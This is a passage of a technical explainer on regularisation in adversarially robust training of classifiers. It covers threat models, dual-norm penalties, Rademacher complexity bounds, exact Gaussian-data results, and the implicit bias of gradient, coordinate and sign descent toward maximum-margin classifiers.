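# Implicit and explicit regularisation in adversarially robust training

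## What is robust empirical risk minimisation, and what counts as regularisation in it?

Robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM), better known as adversarial training, trains classifiers to stay correct when someone slightly alters the input. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights until its average loss on labelled examples is small. Robust ERM does the same, but uses the altered version of each example that has the highest loss. Regularisation is anything that makes a training procedure favour some models over others that fit the examples equally well. A designer can write this preference into the training problem, or it can arise as a side effect of the optimiser and how the model is built.

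### Adversarial examples and the training objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it, and for every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes about sixteen times smaller, computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

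Training against such inputs requires deciding which changes count. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attached a set of allowed perturbations, called the threat model, to every input. This set usually contains every perturbation δ whose ℓp norm is at most a radius ε. With p = ∞, each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. With p = 2, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, and with p = 1 to the sum of the absolute changes. These sets are crude approximations of the changes too small to alter what an image shows. A slight rotation of an image, for example, doesn't change what a human sees in it but can lie well outside all of them.

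Given m training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and a model f with weights w, robust ERM solves

minimise over w: (1/m) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖p ≤ ε of loss( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w), yᵢ ).

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary ERM. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for deep networks at scale, so practitioners approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). For ℓ∞ attacks, PGD starts from a point near the example and takes several small steps along the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the input, projecting back onto the allowed set after each step. The optimiser then updates the weights using the gradient at the perturbed inputs. Robust accuracy measured by attacking a deep network is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might find perturbations that PGD missed.

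### The worst case for a linear classifier

For linear models the approximation is unnecessary. A linear classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w,x⟩, and with labels of +1 and −1 the score y⟨w,x⟩ is positive exactly when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the score by y⟨w,δ⟩. Hölder's inequality limits that change: |⟨w,δ⟩| ≤ ‖w‖p* ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1, and for every w some δ of the full radius reaches the limit. The attacker can choose its sign, so

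min over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖p*.

The norm on the right is the dual norm, which measures how far a perturbation of ℓp size 1 can move a linear score. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Because the usual classification losses fall as the score rises, the lowest score gives the highest loss and the inner maximisation disappears. For the exponential loss, *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) writes the robust training loss as a sum of terms exp(−yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ + ε‖w‖p*).

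For example, a linear classifier with weights w = (2, 1) gives the input x = (2, 1), with label +1, a score of 5. The worst ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 moves each feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which gives x + δ = (1.5, 0.5) and lowers the score to 3.5. This drop of 1.5 equals ε‖w‖₁ = 0.5 × 3. An ℓ2 attack of the same radius would lower the score by at most 0.5 × √5, about 1.12, and an ℓ1 attack by at most 0.5 × 2 = 1.

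In two dimensions the damage is modest, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that it grows with the number of features. If n weights have average magnitude a, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε moves the score by εan, which can be large even when ε is small. For a 784-pixel digit image with ε = 0.25 and every weight of magnitude 0.05, the shift is 9.8. Random changes of ±0.25 per pixel mostly cancel and typically move the same score by about 0.35. Consistent with this calculation, their logistic regression (a linear classifier trained on a smooth loss) for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25.

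### Margin and separability

The closed form also gives the distance from a point to the decision boundary. The attack succeeds once ε‖w‖p* reaches y⟨w,x⟩, so the ℓp distance is y⟨w,x⟩ / ‖w‖p*. The ℓp margin of a classifier is the smallest such distance over the training points, and the ℓp margin of a dataset is the largest margin any linear classifier achieves on it. Data are robustly separable at radius ε when the dataset's margin is at least ε. In that case, some linear classifier labels every training point correctly under every allowed perturbation, leaving aside ties on the boundary.

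The classifier with the largest margin depends on the norm. Suppose the training set consists of the point (2, 1) with label +1 and its mirror image (−2, −1) with label −1. Three weight vectors compare as follows.

| Weights | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1.67 | **2.24** | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2.12 | **3** |

The bold entries are the best any linear classifier can do on these two points. Putting all the weight on the larger feature protects best against an attacker who can move every feature at once, while spreading the weight evenly protects best against an attacker with a fixed total budget.

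### Two ways to break down robust error

Margins are measured on the training data, but training is meant to produce a classifier that performs well on new data. The robust error of a classifier is the share of examples that it gets wrong under the worst allowed perturbation. The robust generalisation gap is accuracy under attack on the training data minus accuracy under attack on new data. A small gap does not by itself show that a classifier is good, because one that always answers "positive" has almost no gap. When the classifier labels every training example correctly under attack, the gap equals its robust error on new data, and most of the theory concerns this case.

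The other breakdown, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, concerns a single population of examples:

robust error = standard error + boundary error.

Standard error is the share of clean examples that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right when clean but wrong when attacked. These examples lie on the correct side of the decision boundary but within ε of it. Reducing one error can increase the other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no standard error, but every input lies within ε of a strip with the opposite label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard error of 50% but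 no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and its robust error is 50%. Two training methods with the same robust error may therefore differ in how much of it is standard error and how much is boundary error.

### Why fitting the data does not settle the model

All three weight vectors in the table classify both training points correctly under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5, as does every other direction within a range about 146 degrees wide. The range is 180 degrees without an attack and about 56 degrees at ε = 1.5. At ε = 2, the ℓ∞ margin of the data, only the direction (1, 0) remains. A stronger attack in training leaves fewer models to choose from, but infinitely many remain at any radius below the margin. High dimension also widens the choice. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that when separable data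 have more features than examples, infinitely many linear classifiers minimise the ordinary training loss.

The loss doesn't single out a direction within the fan either. Multiplying w by 10 multiplies every robust score by 10, so once all the robust scores are positive, the exponential loss falls towards zero as the weights grow, whichever direction in the fan they take. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that when ε is below the dataset's margin, the robust exponential loss has infimum zero and no finite minimiser, so training can go on forever and only the direction of w matters. They also proved that when ε is above the margin, the loss has exactly one finite minimiser, so any optimiser that minimises it ends at the same weights. The algorithm can therefore select among linear models only when ε is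 below the margin.

The selection affects robustness on new data. Suppose two new examples with label +1 are at (0.4, 1.5) and (1, −0.8), and the attacker again has ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞. All three weight vectors classify both clean examples correctly. Under attack, (1, 0) misclassifies only the first example, while (2, 1) and (1, 1) misclassify only the second. Whether the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ margin on the training data is also the most robust on new data therefore depends on which kind of example is more common, and this can't be determined from zero robust training error.

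### Explicit penalties and implicit bias

Explicit regularisation is a penalty or constraint on the weights that the designer writes into the training problem. A typical penalty adds λ‖w‖r to the loss. A constraint keeps ‖w‖r below some limit. The designer chooses the penalty strength λ and the norm ℓr, which need not be related to the attack norm ℓp. The most familiar example in deep learning is weight decay, which in its standard form penalises the squared ℓ2 norm.

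This definition excludes some related terms. The term ε‖w‖p* in the robust loss comes from the threat model, although it looks like a penalty. It sits inside the loss of each example, where its effect can fade as the model grows confident. TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, adds a term that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. They reasonably call this regularisation, but it acts on predictions and does not penalise the size of the weights.

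Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is a preference among equally good fits that no term in the training problem specifies. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give a small case with a linear model, the squared loss and one training example, x = (1, 2) with target 1. Every w on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent moves w only in the direction of x, so it ends at the point on that line nearest to its start. From (0, 0) it reaches (0.2, 0.4), and from (1, 1) it reaches (0.6, 0.2).

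Initialisation is thus one source of implicit bias. The others are these:

- The optimiser turns the same gradient into different moves, and so follows a different path through the weights.
- The architecture, or more narrowly the parameterisation, changes what a step does. A diagonal linear network writes each weight of a linear model as u₊² − u₋² and trains u₊ and u₋. It can express exactly the same classifiers as before, but a small gradient step now changes each weight in proportion to u₊² + u₋², so coordinates that are already large move faster.
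- The loss determines whether training stops at a point, as with the squared loss, or carries on along a direction, as with the exponential and logistic losses.
- Step size, momentum and batch size matter for some algorithms and hardly at all for others. Gunasekar and colleagues show that none of them affects where gradient descent from zero ends up under the squared loss, provided it converges. Sign descent, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, is more sensitive. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) proves that on one constructed dataset, with updates from a single example at a time, its limiting direction depends on the labels and the signs of the inputs and ignores the inputs' magnitudes.
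- Stopping time picks one model from the path. It matters more than usual here, because robust test error can rise late in training while robust training loss is still falling, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found.

Regularisation is explicit when a preference for some solutions over others is part of the training problem, and implicit when it comes from the procedure that solves the problem. Implicit regularisation can be deliberate. Engineers use early stopping on purpose, for example, and Rice and colleagues call it an old form of implicit regularisation.

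### Steepest descent

Optimisers are easiest to compare when they differ in only one respect, and steepest descent methods differ only in the norm they use to measure the size of a move. At each iteration, a steepest descent method computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights, finds the move u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 that minimises ⟨u, g⟩, and changes the weights by u multiplied by a step size.

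| Method | Norm on the step | Unit step | First step in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | −g / ‖g‖₂ | along (2, 1) |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry, by 1 | along (1, 0) |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | −sign(g), so every weight changes by 1 | along (1, 1) |

Many versions also multiply the step by the dual norm of g, which turns the first row into the familiar −g without changing the direction of any update. The last column applies the updates to the two-point training set above, starting from w = 0. Every score is zero at w = 0, with or without an attack, so Li and colleagues use the clean examples for the first iteration, and −g points along (2, 1).

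The first steps of the three algorithms match the three rows of the margin table. Coordinate descent moves towards the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ margin, gradient descent towards the one with the largest ℓ2 margin, and sign descent towards the one with the largest ℓ1 margin. They match because, for a single point and its mirror image, finding the best unit step and finding the largest margin are the same calculation. We can conclude little from this about real training, where the gradient combines many examples and the attack shifts each of them from the second iteration on.

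### The question as an experiment

Tsilivis and colleagues report that both the optimiser and the architecture can change the robustness of an adversarially trained model. How much they change it, compared with what a designer can achieve by penalising the weights, is something that an experiment can measure. It holds the training data and the threat model fixed, including p and ε, and evaluates every model with the same attack. The runs should also reach the same robust training error, ideally zero, because otherwise a difference on new data may only show that one optimiser fitted the training set less well. Two measurements then follow:

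- With the penalty held fixed or absent, how much does robust test error change when only the optimiser or the parameterisation changes?
- With the optimiser and the parameterisation held fixed, how much does it change when only the norm or the strength of the penalty changes?

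## Which explicit penalty suits which attack?

An attack of size ε lowers every score of a linear classifier by ε‖w‖p*, so the natural norm to penalise is the dual of the attack's norm. An ℓ1 penalty therefore suits ℓ∞ attacks, and an ℓ2 penalty such as weight decay suits ℓ2 attacks.

Other penalties control the dual norm only loosely. For example, two classifiers for 784-pixel images can both have weights with an ℓ2 norm of 1 but different ℓ1 norms. The ℓ1 norm is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel, and 28 if the weight is spread evenly, with 1/28 on each pixel. An ℓ2 penalty is the same for both classifiers, but an ℓ∞ attack moves the second one's scores 28 times as far.

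This argument is incomplete, because the robust training loss already contains the term ε‖w‖p*. Training therefore accounts for the attack on the training examples even without an explicit penalty, so adding one is justified only if it improves performance on new data.

### Rademacher complexity

Robust classifiers can do much worse on new data than on training data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with about 96% robust accuracy on the training images and 47% on the test images. Gaps like this can arise when a class of models is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the training sample.

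Rademacher complexity measures that flexibility. Each of the m training examples gets a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each set of signs, we take the largest value of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) over all functions f in the class. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this largest value over all possible sets of signs. Because the signs contain no information about the inputs, a high complexity means that the class can fit noise. The robust version replaces f(xᵢ) with the worst-case score of each example.

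The complexity limits the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every classifier in the class satisfies

robust error on new data ≤ robust margin loss on training data + (2/ρ) × robust complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

The margin loss of an example is 1 if its worst-case score is zero or less, falls linearly as the score rises from zero to ρ, and is 0 if the score is at least ρ. The last term depends only on the number of examples and the confidence level, so the choice of penalty affects only the first two terms.

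The VC dimension, an older measure of flexibility, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Yin and colleagues note that it does not increase under attack for linear classifiers, so it can't explain why robust generalisation is harder than ordinary generalisation.

### Where the dimension comes from

Yin and colleagues worked out the robust complexity of linear classifiers for ℓ∞ attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to every ℓp attack. For inputs with d features and weights limited to ‖w‖r ≤ W, they proved that

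robust complexity ≤ ordinary complexity + ε · W · max(d^(1/p* − 1/r), 1) / (2√m).

Limiting a norm and penalising it are two ways of posing the same convex problem, so the bound is also relevant to penalties.

The extra term comes from the worst-case score, yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖p*. Multiplying these scores by the coin flips and averaging gives two parts: the clean scores, which give the ordinary complexity, and −εv‖w‖p*, where v is the average of the flips. This average is typically about 1/√m in size and is as often negative as positive. The second part is largest at w = 0, where it is zero, when v is positive, and at the w with the largest dual norm in the class when v is negative. On average, the attack therefore adds at most ε/(2√m) times the largest dual norm that the limit allows.

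If r ≤ p*, the dual norm never exceeds the ℓr norm, so its largest value is at most W, whatever the dimension d. If r > p*, its largest value is W·d^(1/p* − 1/r), reached when all the weights have equal magnitude. For ℓ∞ attacks on 784-pixel images, W is multiplied by 1 under an ℓ1 limit, 28 under an ℓ2 limit and about 85 under an ℓ3 limit.

A better proof would not remove this factor, because Awasthi and colleagues also proved that the robust complexity is at least the ordinary complexity and at least the extra term divided by √2. They advise regularising with some r between 1 and p*, since any larger r introduces a dependence on dimension.

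Yin and colleagues tested the ℓ∞ case by training linear classifiers on 1,000 randomly chosen images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Over ten runs per setting, the robust generalisation gap shrank as they strengthened an ℓ1 penalty. This is limited evidence for the ℓ1 penalty, because a heavy penalty can narrow the gap just by worsening the fit to the training data, and the experiment had no ℓ2 penalty for comparison.

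Their test of dimension is more informative. They made versions of the images with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, keeping each image's ℓ2 norm fixed, and found a larger gap at higher dimension. In the largest version, four pixels of half the brightness replace each original pixel. For a linear classifier that weights the four equally, moving each by ε has the same effect as moving the original pixel by 2ε. Quadrupling the number of features therefore doubles the strength of the attack, in line with the factor of √d in the bound for an ℓ2 limit.

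### Sparse and dense problems

However, comparing norms at the same bound W is misleading, because far fewer classifiers have an ℓ1 norm below 10 than an ℓ2 norm below 10. The ℓ1 class is less complex partly because it is smaller, and it may be too small to contain a good classifier.

Tsilivis and colleagues corrected for this. They assumed that some true weight vector w* labels every example correctly under attack, and they made each class just large enough to contain it, so that W is ‖w*‖₁ for the ℓ1 class and ‖w*‖₂ for the ℓ2 class. They then bounded the robust error of the classifiers in each class that have the largest robust margin on the training data. For ℓ∞ attacks, and leaving out a common factor of 1/(2√m) and the confidence term, the bounds are

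ℓ1: maxᵢ‖xᵢ‖∞ · ‖w*‖₁ · √(2 ln 2d) + ε‖w*‖₁

ℓ2: maxᵢ‖xᵢ‖₂ · ‖w*‖₂ + ε√d · ‖w*‖₂.

Each bound has a clean term, which remains when there is no attack, and an attack term proportional to ε. Which bound is lower depends on how many entries of w* and of the inputs are zero. The table gives the bounds for d = 1,024 features. A dense vector has 1,024 nonzero entries and a sparse one has k = 4, and every nonzero entry has magnitude 1.

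| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 bound | ℓ2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 4,000 + 1,024ε | 1,024 + 1,024ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 15.6 + 4ε | 64 + 64ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 4,000 + 1,024ε | 64 + 1,024ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 15.6 + 4ε | 4 + 64ε |

The effect of choosing the wrong norm is clearest when both the weights and the inputs are sparse. Without an attack, the ℓ2 bound is lower by only a factor of about four, because of the logarithm in the ℓ1 bound. The attack term is 4ε for ℓ1 and 64ε for ℓ2, because the ℓ2 class also contains classifiers that spread their weight over all 1,024 features. The two bounds cross near ε = 0.19, but their constants are too loose to locate the real crossing point. With sparse weights and dense inputs, ℓ1 has the lower bound at every ε.

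When both are dense, the attack terms are equal. Tsilivis and colleagues ignore the logarithmic factor, so they expect the ℓ2 penalty to do slightly better without an attack and the two penalties to perform about equally under strong attacks.

Dense weights with sparse inputs are the exception to the dual-norm rule, because ℓ2 then has the lower bound even against ℓ∞ attacks. Each input has only four nonzero features, so a clean score can't exceed 4, while an attacker who moves all 1,024 features by ε shifts the score by 1,024ε. The true classifier therefore withstands attacks only up to ε = 4/1,024, or about 0.004. Within that limit, the attack term is at most 4 in both bounds, so the clean terms, 4,000 for ℓ1 and 64 for ℓ2, determine which bound is lower.

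Exceptions like this one can only come from the clean term, because no penalty has a smaller attack term than a limit on the dual norm. Any class that contains w* has a largest dual norm of at least ‖w*‖p*, and a dual-norm limit can achieve that value. For the attack term, the same reasoning favours r = p* over the other values in the advised range of 1 to p*. Against ℓ2 attacks, an ℓ1 limit also avoids the dimension factor, but it must be set at 1,024 to admit a dense w* with 1,024 entries of magnitude 1, whereas an ℓ2 limit of 32 is enough.

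### What upper bounds can rank

An upper bound only limits how high the error can be, so a penalty whose guarantee is four times worse than another's may still give the more robust classifier. The lower bound of Awasthi and colleagues doesn't show which penalty is better either, because it concerns the complexity of the whole class, and training returns only one member of it. The bounds are more useful for showing how the guarantee scales. With an ℓ2 limit and an ℓ∞ attack, for instance, doubling the number of features requires twice as many examples to keep the attack term the same.

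The bounds did not correctly rank two norms in simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues. With dense weights and dense inputs, learners that favour a small ℓ1 norm and learners that favour a small ℓ2 norm generalised about equally well without an attack. Under ℓ∞ attacks, with few training examples, the robust generalisation gap was more than 20 percentage points smaller for the small-ℓ1 learners, although the bounds suggest a rough tie. The learners' norms came from the optimiser or the parameterisation, without any penalty. The simulations gave more support to the exception, since with dense weights and very sparse inputs the small-ℓ1 learner had no advantage at some attack strengths.

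### Exact errors for Gaussian data

Ranking the penalties reliably requires the errors themselves. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) calculates them for a simplified problem. Each input x has d independent standard Gaussian features, and its label is the sign of ⟨w*,x⟩, with or without noise, where w* is a random weight vector with i.i.d. entries. The learner minimises a robust loss plus λ Σⱼ|wⱼ|^r. The number of examples m and the dimension d go to infinity with m/d fixed.

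In this limit the errors no longer vary from one training set to another. They depend on the learned weights ŵ through only three numbers, which Vilucchio and colleagues call summary statistics:

- ⟨w*,ŵ⟩/d measures how much the learned weights overlap with the true ones.
- ‖ŵ‖₂²/d measures the overall size of the learned weights, and with it the typical size of a clean score.
- ‖ŵ‖p* raised to the power p* and divided by d measures how far an attack can move a score.

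Vilucchio and colleagues found these numbers without solving the full training problem. They used Gordon's min-max theorem, which relates an optimisation over a large random matrix to a simpler one over two random vectors. This gave them a small system of equations, which a computer solves by iteration.

The robust error is the sum of the standard error and the boundary error. Without label noise, the standard error is the angle between ŵ and w* divided by 180 degrees, so a classifier at right angles to w* is wrong half the time. The boundary error depends on both this angle and the ratio ε‖ŵ‖p* / ‖ŵ‖₂. For Gaussian inputs, the clean score has standard deviation ‖ŵ‖₂ and the attack moves it by ε‖ŵ‖p*, so the ratio is the attack's reach in standard deviations. Inputs whose scores lie within that reach of zero are vulnerable.

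The values of ε below are in rescaled units. For an ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.2 means that the attack can change each feature by up to 0.2/√d, or about 0.006 when d = 1,000. Without the rescaling, the attack would overwhelm any classifier with evenly spread weights as d grew.

### Why ℓ1 wins when data are scarce

Vilucchio and colleagues compared ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2, choosing the best λ for each. When there were few examples relative to features, the ℓ1 penalty gave the lowest robust error. Simulations with d = 1,000 followed the theoretical curves.

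The advantage comes from the boundary error, which vanishes under the ℓ1 penalty as m/d approaches zero but levels off at a positive value under the other two. Evenly spread weights have an ℓ1 norm √d times their ℓ2 norm, which cancels the 1/√d in the attack. The attack then reaches 0.2 standard deviations on either side of the boundary, a range that contains about 16% of inputs. A classifier that is barely better than guessing classifies about half of these inputs correctly when they are clean, so its boundary error is about 8%.

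Sparse weights shrink the vulnerable range because, with k nonzero weights, the ℓ1 norm is at most √k times the ℓ2 norm, so the attack reaches at most 0.2√(k/d) standard deviations. An ℓ1-penalised fit to m examples can always be achieved with at most m nonzero weights, so the reach should shrink at least as fast as √(m/d). Vilucchio and colleagues fitted their numerical solutions at ε = 0.3 with a weak fixed penalty. Their fits imply that the reach falls roughly as (m/d)^0.51 under the ℓ1 penalty, which agrees with this bound, and hardly changes under ℓ2 or ℓ3.

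In the same fits, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights falls towards zero as (m/d)^0.91 under ℓ1 and as (m/d)^0.50 under ℓ2. With very few examples, the ℓ1 classifier is therefore less aligned with the true weights and makes more errors on clean inputs. Its robust error is lower only because the reduction in boundary error is larger than the increase in error on clean inputs. This extreme case has little practical value, since every penalty gives an error close to 50% on clean inputs.

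The comparison at moderate amounts of data is more useful. Vilucchio and colleagues mapped the difference in robust error between ℓ2 and ℓ1 for values of ε up to about 0.5 and a range of ratios m/d, again with the best λ for each penalty. The ℓ1 penalty has lower robust error by up to about 10 percentage points when the attack is strong and data are scarce, while ℓ2 has lower error by up to about 4 points when the attack is weak and data are more plentiful. Gaussian inputs are dense, and if the true weights are also dense, this is the case in which the upper bounds gave ℓ1 no advantage at any attack strength.

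### The best exponent changes gradually

The exponent r in the penalty can take any value from 1 upwards, so the choice is not limited to ℓ1 and ℓ2. Vilucchio and colleagues found that, with as many examples as features and an ℓ∞ attack, the best exponent is close to 2 when ε is near zero and moves smoothly to 1 as ε grows. At intermediate attack strengths, a penalty such as Σⱼ|wⱼ|^1.5 beats both ℓ1 and ℓ2. Tuning λ does not cause this pattern, since the best exponent also fell towards 1 when they kept λ fixed at a small value.

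For other attacks, the best exponent moves towards that of the attack's dual norm. Against ℓ2 attacks, it approaches 2 as ε grows. Against ℓ3/2 attacks, whose dual norm is ℓ3, it rises towards 3. The complexity bound does not explain the preference for ℓ3 over ℓ1 or ℓ2 at equal W, because all three avoid the dimension factor. The preference is consistent with the argument about the smallest class that contains w*.

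### Attacks that are stronger in some directions

An ℓp norm treats all features alike, but an attacker may be able to change some features more than others. Vilucchio and colleagues describe such attacks with a Mahalanobis norm, √(δᵀΣδ), where the matrix Σ sets how heavily a change in each direction counts towards the attack's limit. For example, if an attack on two features must satisfy √(δ₁² + 4δ₂²) ≤ ε, the attacker can move the first feature by ε or the second by ε/2. The worst attack lowers the score by ε√(w₁² + w₂²/4), so the matching penalty is w₁² + w₂²/4. This penalises a weight on the first feature four times as much as an equal weight on the second, because the attacker can move the first feature twice as far.

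The dual of the norm defined by Σ is the norm defined by its inverse. Vilucchio and colleagues proved that, among penalties whose matrix has the same eigenvectors as Σ, the inverse gives the smallest attack term in the complexity bound for every w*, when the class is just large enough to contain that w*. They also derived exact asymptotic errors for this setting, which again depend on three summary statistics.

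A further experiment compared three penalties on data with two equal blocks of features, one of which the attacker could move roughly 1.6 times as far as the other. The penalties used Σ, its inverse, and the plain ℓ2 norm. The inverse gave the lowest robust error at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and its advantage over the other two grew with ε.

All these exact results assume Gaussian inputs. Vilucchio and colleagues point to other learning problems in which non-Gaussian data behave as Gaussian theory predicts, but they did not prove that this holds for adversarial training. They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s under ℓ∞ attacks, and the ℓ1 penalty again gave the lowest robust error. But this task is very easy. All error rates were below about 1.3% on 1,000 test images, so the ranking depends on a dozen images at most.

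## Can ordinary training be robust through the choice of optimiser alone?

Training on clean data without a penalty can produce a linear classifier that resists attacks. Each steepest descent method moves towards the classifier with the largest margin against one kind of attack, which depends on the norm used to measure the method's steps. However, this result applies only to the training points, and reaching that classifier can take an impractical number of steps.

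### Where steepest descent ends up

Suppose that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly and that training uses the exponential loss. The weights then grow without limit, but their direction can settle. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent it converges to the direction of the vector ŵ that solves

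minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example.

After t steps the weights are roughly ŵ log t. Their limiting direction does not depend on the starting point, or on the step size if it is small enough. The logistic loss gives the same direction, because only the tail of the loss matters and both losses have exponential tails.

The gradient is a sum over the examples, each multiplied by the exponential of minus its score. An example with a score of 10 therefore has about 22,000 times as much influence as one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, so do the differences between scores, until only the examples nearest the boundary still move the weights. The direction of the weights then becomes a combination of these examples with non-negative coefficients, and this property identifies ŵ.

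Gunasekar and colleagues proved the corresponding result for steepest descent in any norm. Their proof compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the weights grow, and its main steps are short:

1. Let γ be the largest value such that some w with ‖w‖ = 1 gives every training example a score of at least γ. Moving the weights by a small distance η along this w multiplies every term of the exponential loss by at most e^(−γη).
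2. The steepest descent step reduces the loss at least as much, to first order, because it is the best step of its length.
3. After the weights have travelled a total distance D, the loss is therefore at most about e^(−γD), up to a constant factor. No single term can exceed the total, so every score is at least γD minus a constant.
4. The norm of the weights is at most D plus a constant. The smallest score divided by the norm therefore approaches γ, which is the largest possible value.

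The argument holds only for small steps, because the first-order comparison fails for larger ones. Gunasekar and colleagues note that coordinate descent can fail to reach the limit if it always takes the step that reduces the loss most along the chosen coordinate, because such steps can be infinitely long.

The loss also matters. Under the squared loss, where training converges to a finite point, Gunasekar and colleagues found no comparable rule for general norms. In their example with steps measured in the ℓ4/3 norm, the end point depended on the step size, and even infinitesimal steps did not lead to the minimum-norm solution.

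### Why the smallest norm gives the largest margin

The link to robustness is older than deep learning. Faghri and colleagues take it from a 2009 textbook on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. The ℓp margin of a classifier, which limits the size of the attacks that it withstands on every training point, is

minᵢ yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ / ‖w‖p*.

Multiplying w by a positive number changes neither this ratio nor any prediction. We can therefore rescale every classifier that fits the data so that its smallest score is 1. Its margin is then 1/‖w‖p*, so maximising the margin means minimising ‖w‖p*.

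Steepest descent with steps measured in the ℓq norm finds the w with the smallest ‖w‖q, so it gives the largest margin against attacks measured in the dual norm of ℓq. Gradient descent is therefore best against ℓ2 attacks, coordinate descent (ℓ1 steps) against ℓ∞ attacks, and sign descent (ℓ∞ steps) against ℓ1 attacks.

A single training point, x = (2, 1) with label +1, is enough to show this. The gradient of the exponential loss at any w is a negative multiple of (2, 1), so when started from zero, each method keeps moving in the direction of its first step. The three directions and their margins are therefore the same as in the earlier margin table. Here the weights are rescaled to give a score of 1, so each margin is one divided by a norm of the weights.

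| Optimiser | Rescaled weights | ℓ∞ margin, 1/‖w‖₁ | ℓ2 margin, 1/‖w‖₂ | ℓ1 margin, 1/‖w‖∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.67 | **2.24** | 2.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| Sign descent | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.5 | 2.12 | **3** |

Of the three optimisers, sign descent has the largest ℓ1 margin and the smallest ℓ∞ margin, so the optimiser that is best against one attack can be the worst against another.

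Many papers name these margins after the norm of the weights, so they say sign descent maximises the "ℓ∞ margin". *Flavors of Margin* (2024) names them after the norm of the attack and calls the same quantity the ℓ1 margin. The table also uses this convention.

### Testing the optimisers

Faghri and colleagues tested the pairing on synthetic data. They drew inputs with 100 independent standard Gaussian features and labelled them with a random linear classifier. The number of training points ranged from about 3 to 100. They trained linear classifiers with each of the three optimisers for up to 10,000 steps, tuned the step sizes, and found the largest attack that left every training point correctly classified.

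For each attack norm, the model trained with the matching optimiser withstood the largest attacks, and its advantage grew with the number of features per training point. Faghri and colleagues computed the exact optimum with a convex solver. Coordinate descent fell slightly short of it because it converges more slowly than gradient descent. A very weak penalty on the matching norm worked about as well as the matching optimiser. Adversarial training also reached the optimum when they set its ε to the dataset's margin. Ordinary training doesn't need this margin, which in practice nobody knows in advance.

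The guarantee also leaves out the intercept, the constant b that most linear classifiers add to the score. The usual remedy is to give every input an extra feature that always equals 1 and treat b as its weight. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖₂² + b², which generally gives a different classifier from minimising ‖w‖₂ alone. The largest margin requires minimising ‖w‖₂ alone, because an attacker can't change the constant feature. Faghri and colleagues suggest subtracting the mean from the data instead and training without an intercept.

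### How long the limit takes

Gradient descent approaches the maximum ℓ2 margin very slowly. Soudry and colleagues proved that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the gap to the maximum margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

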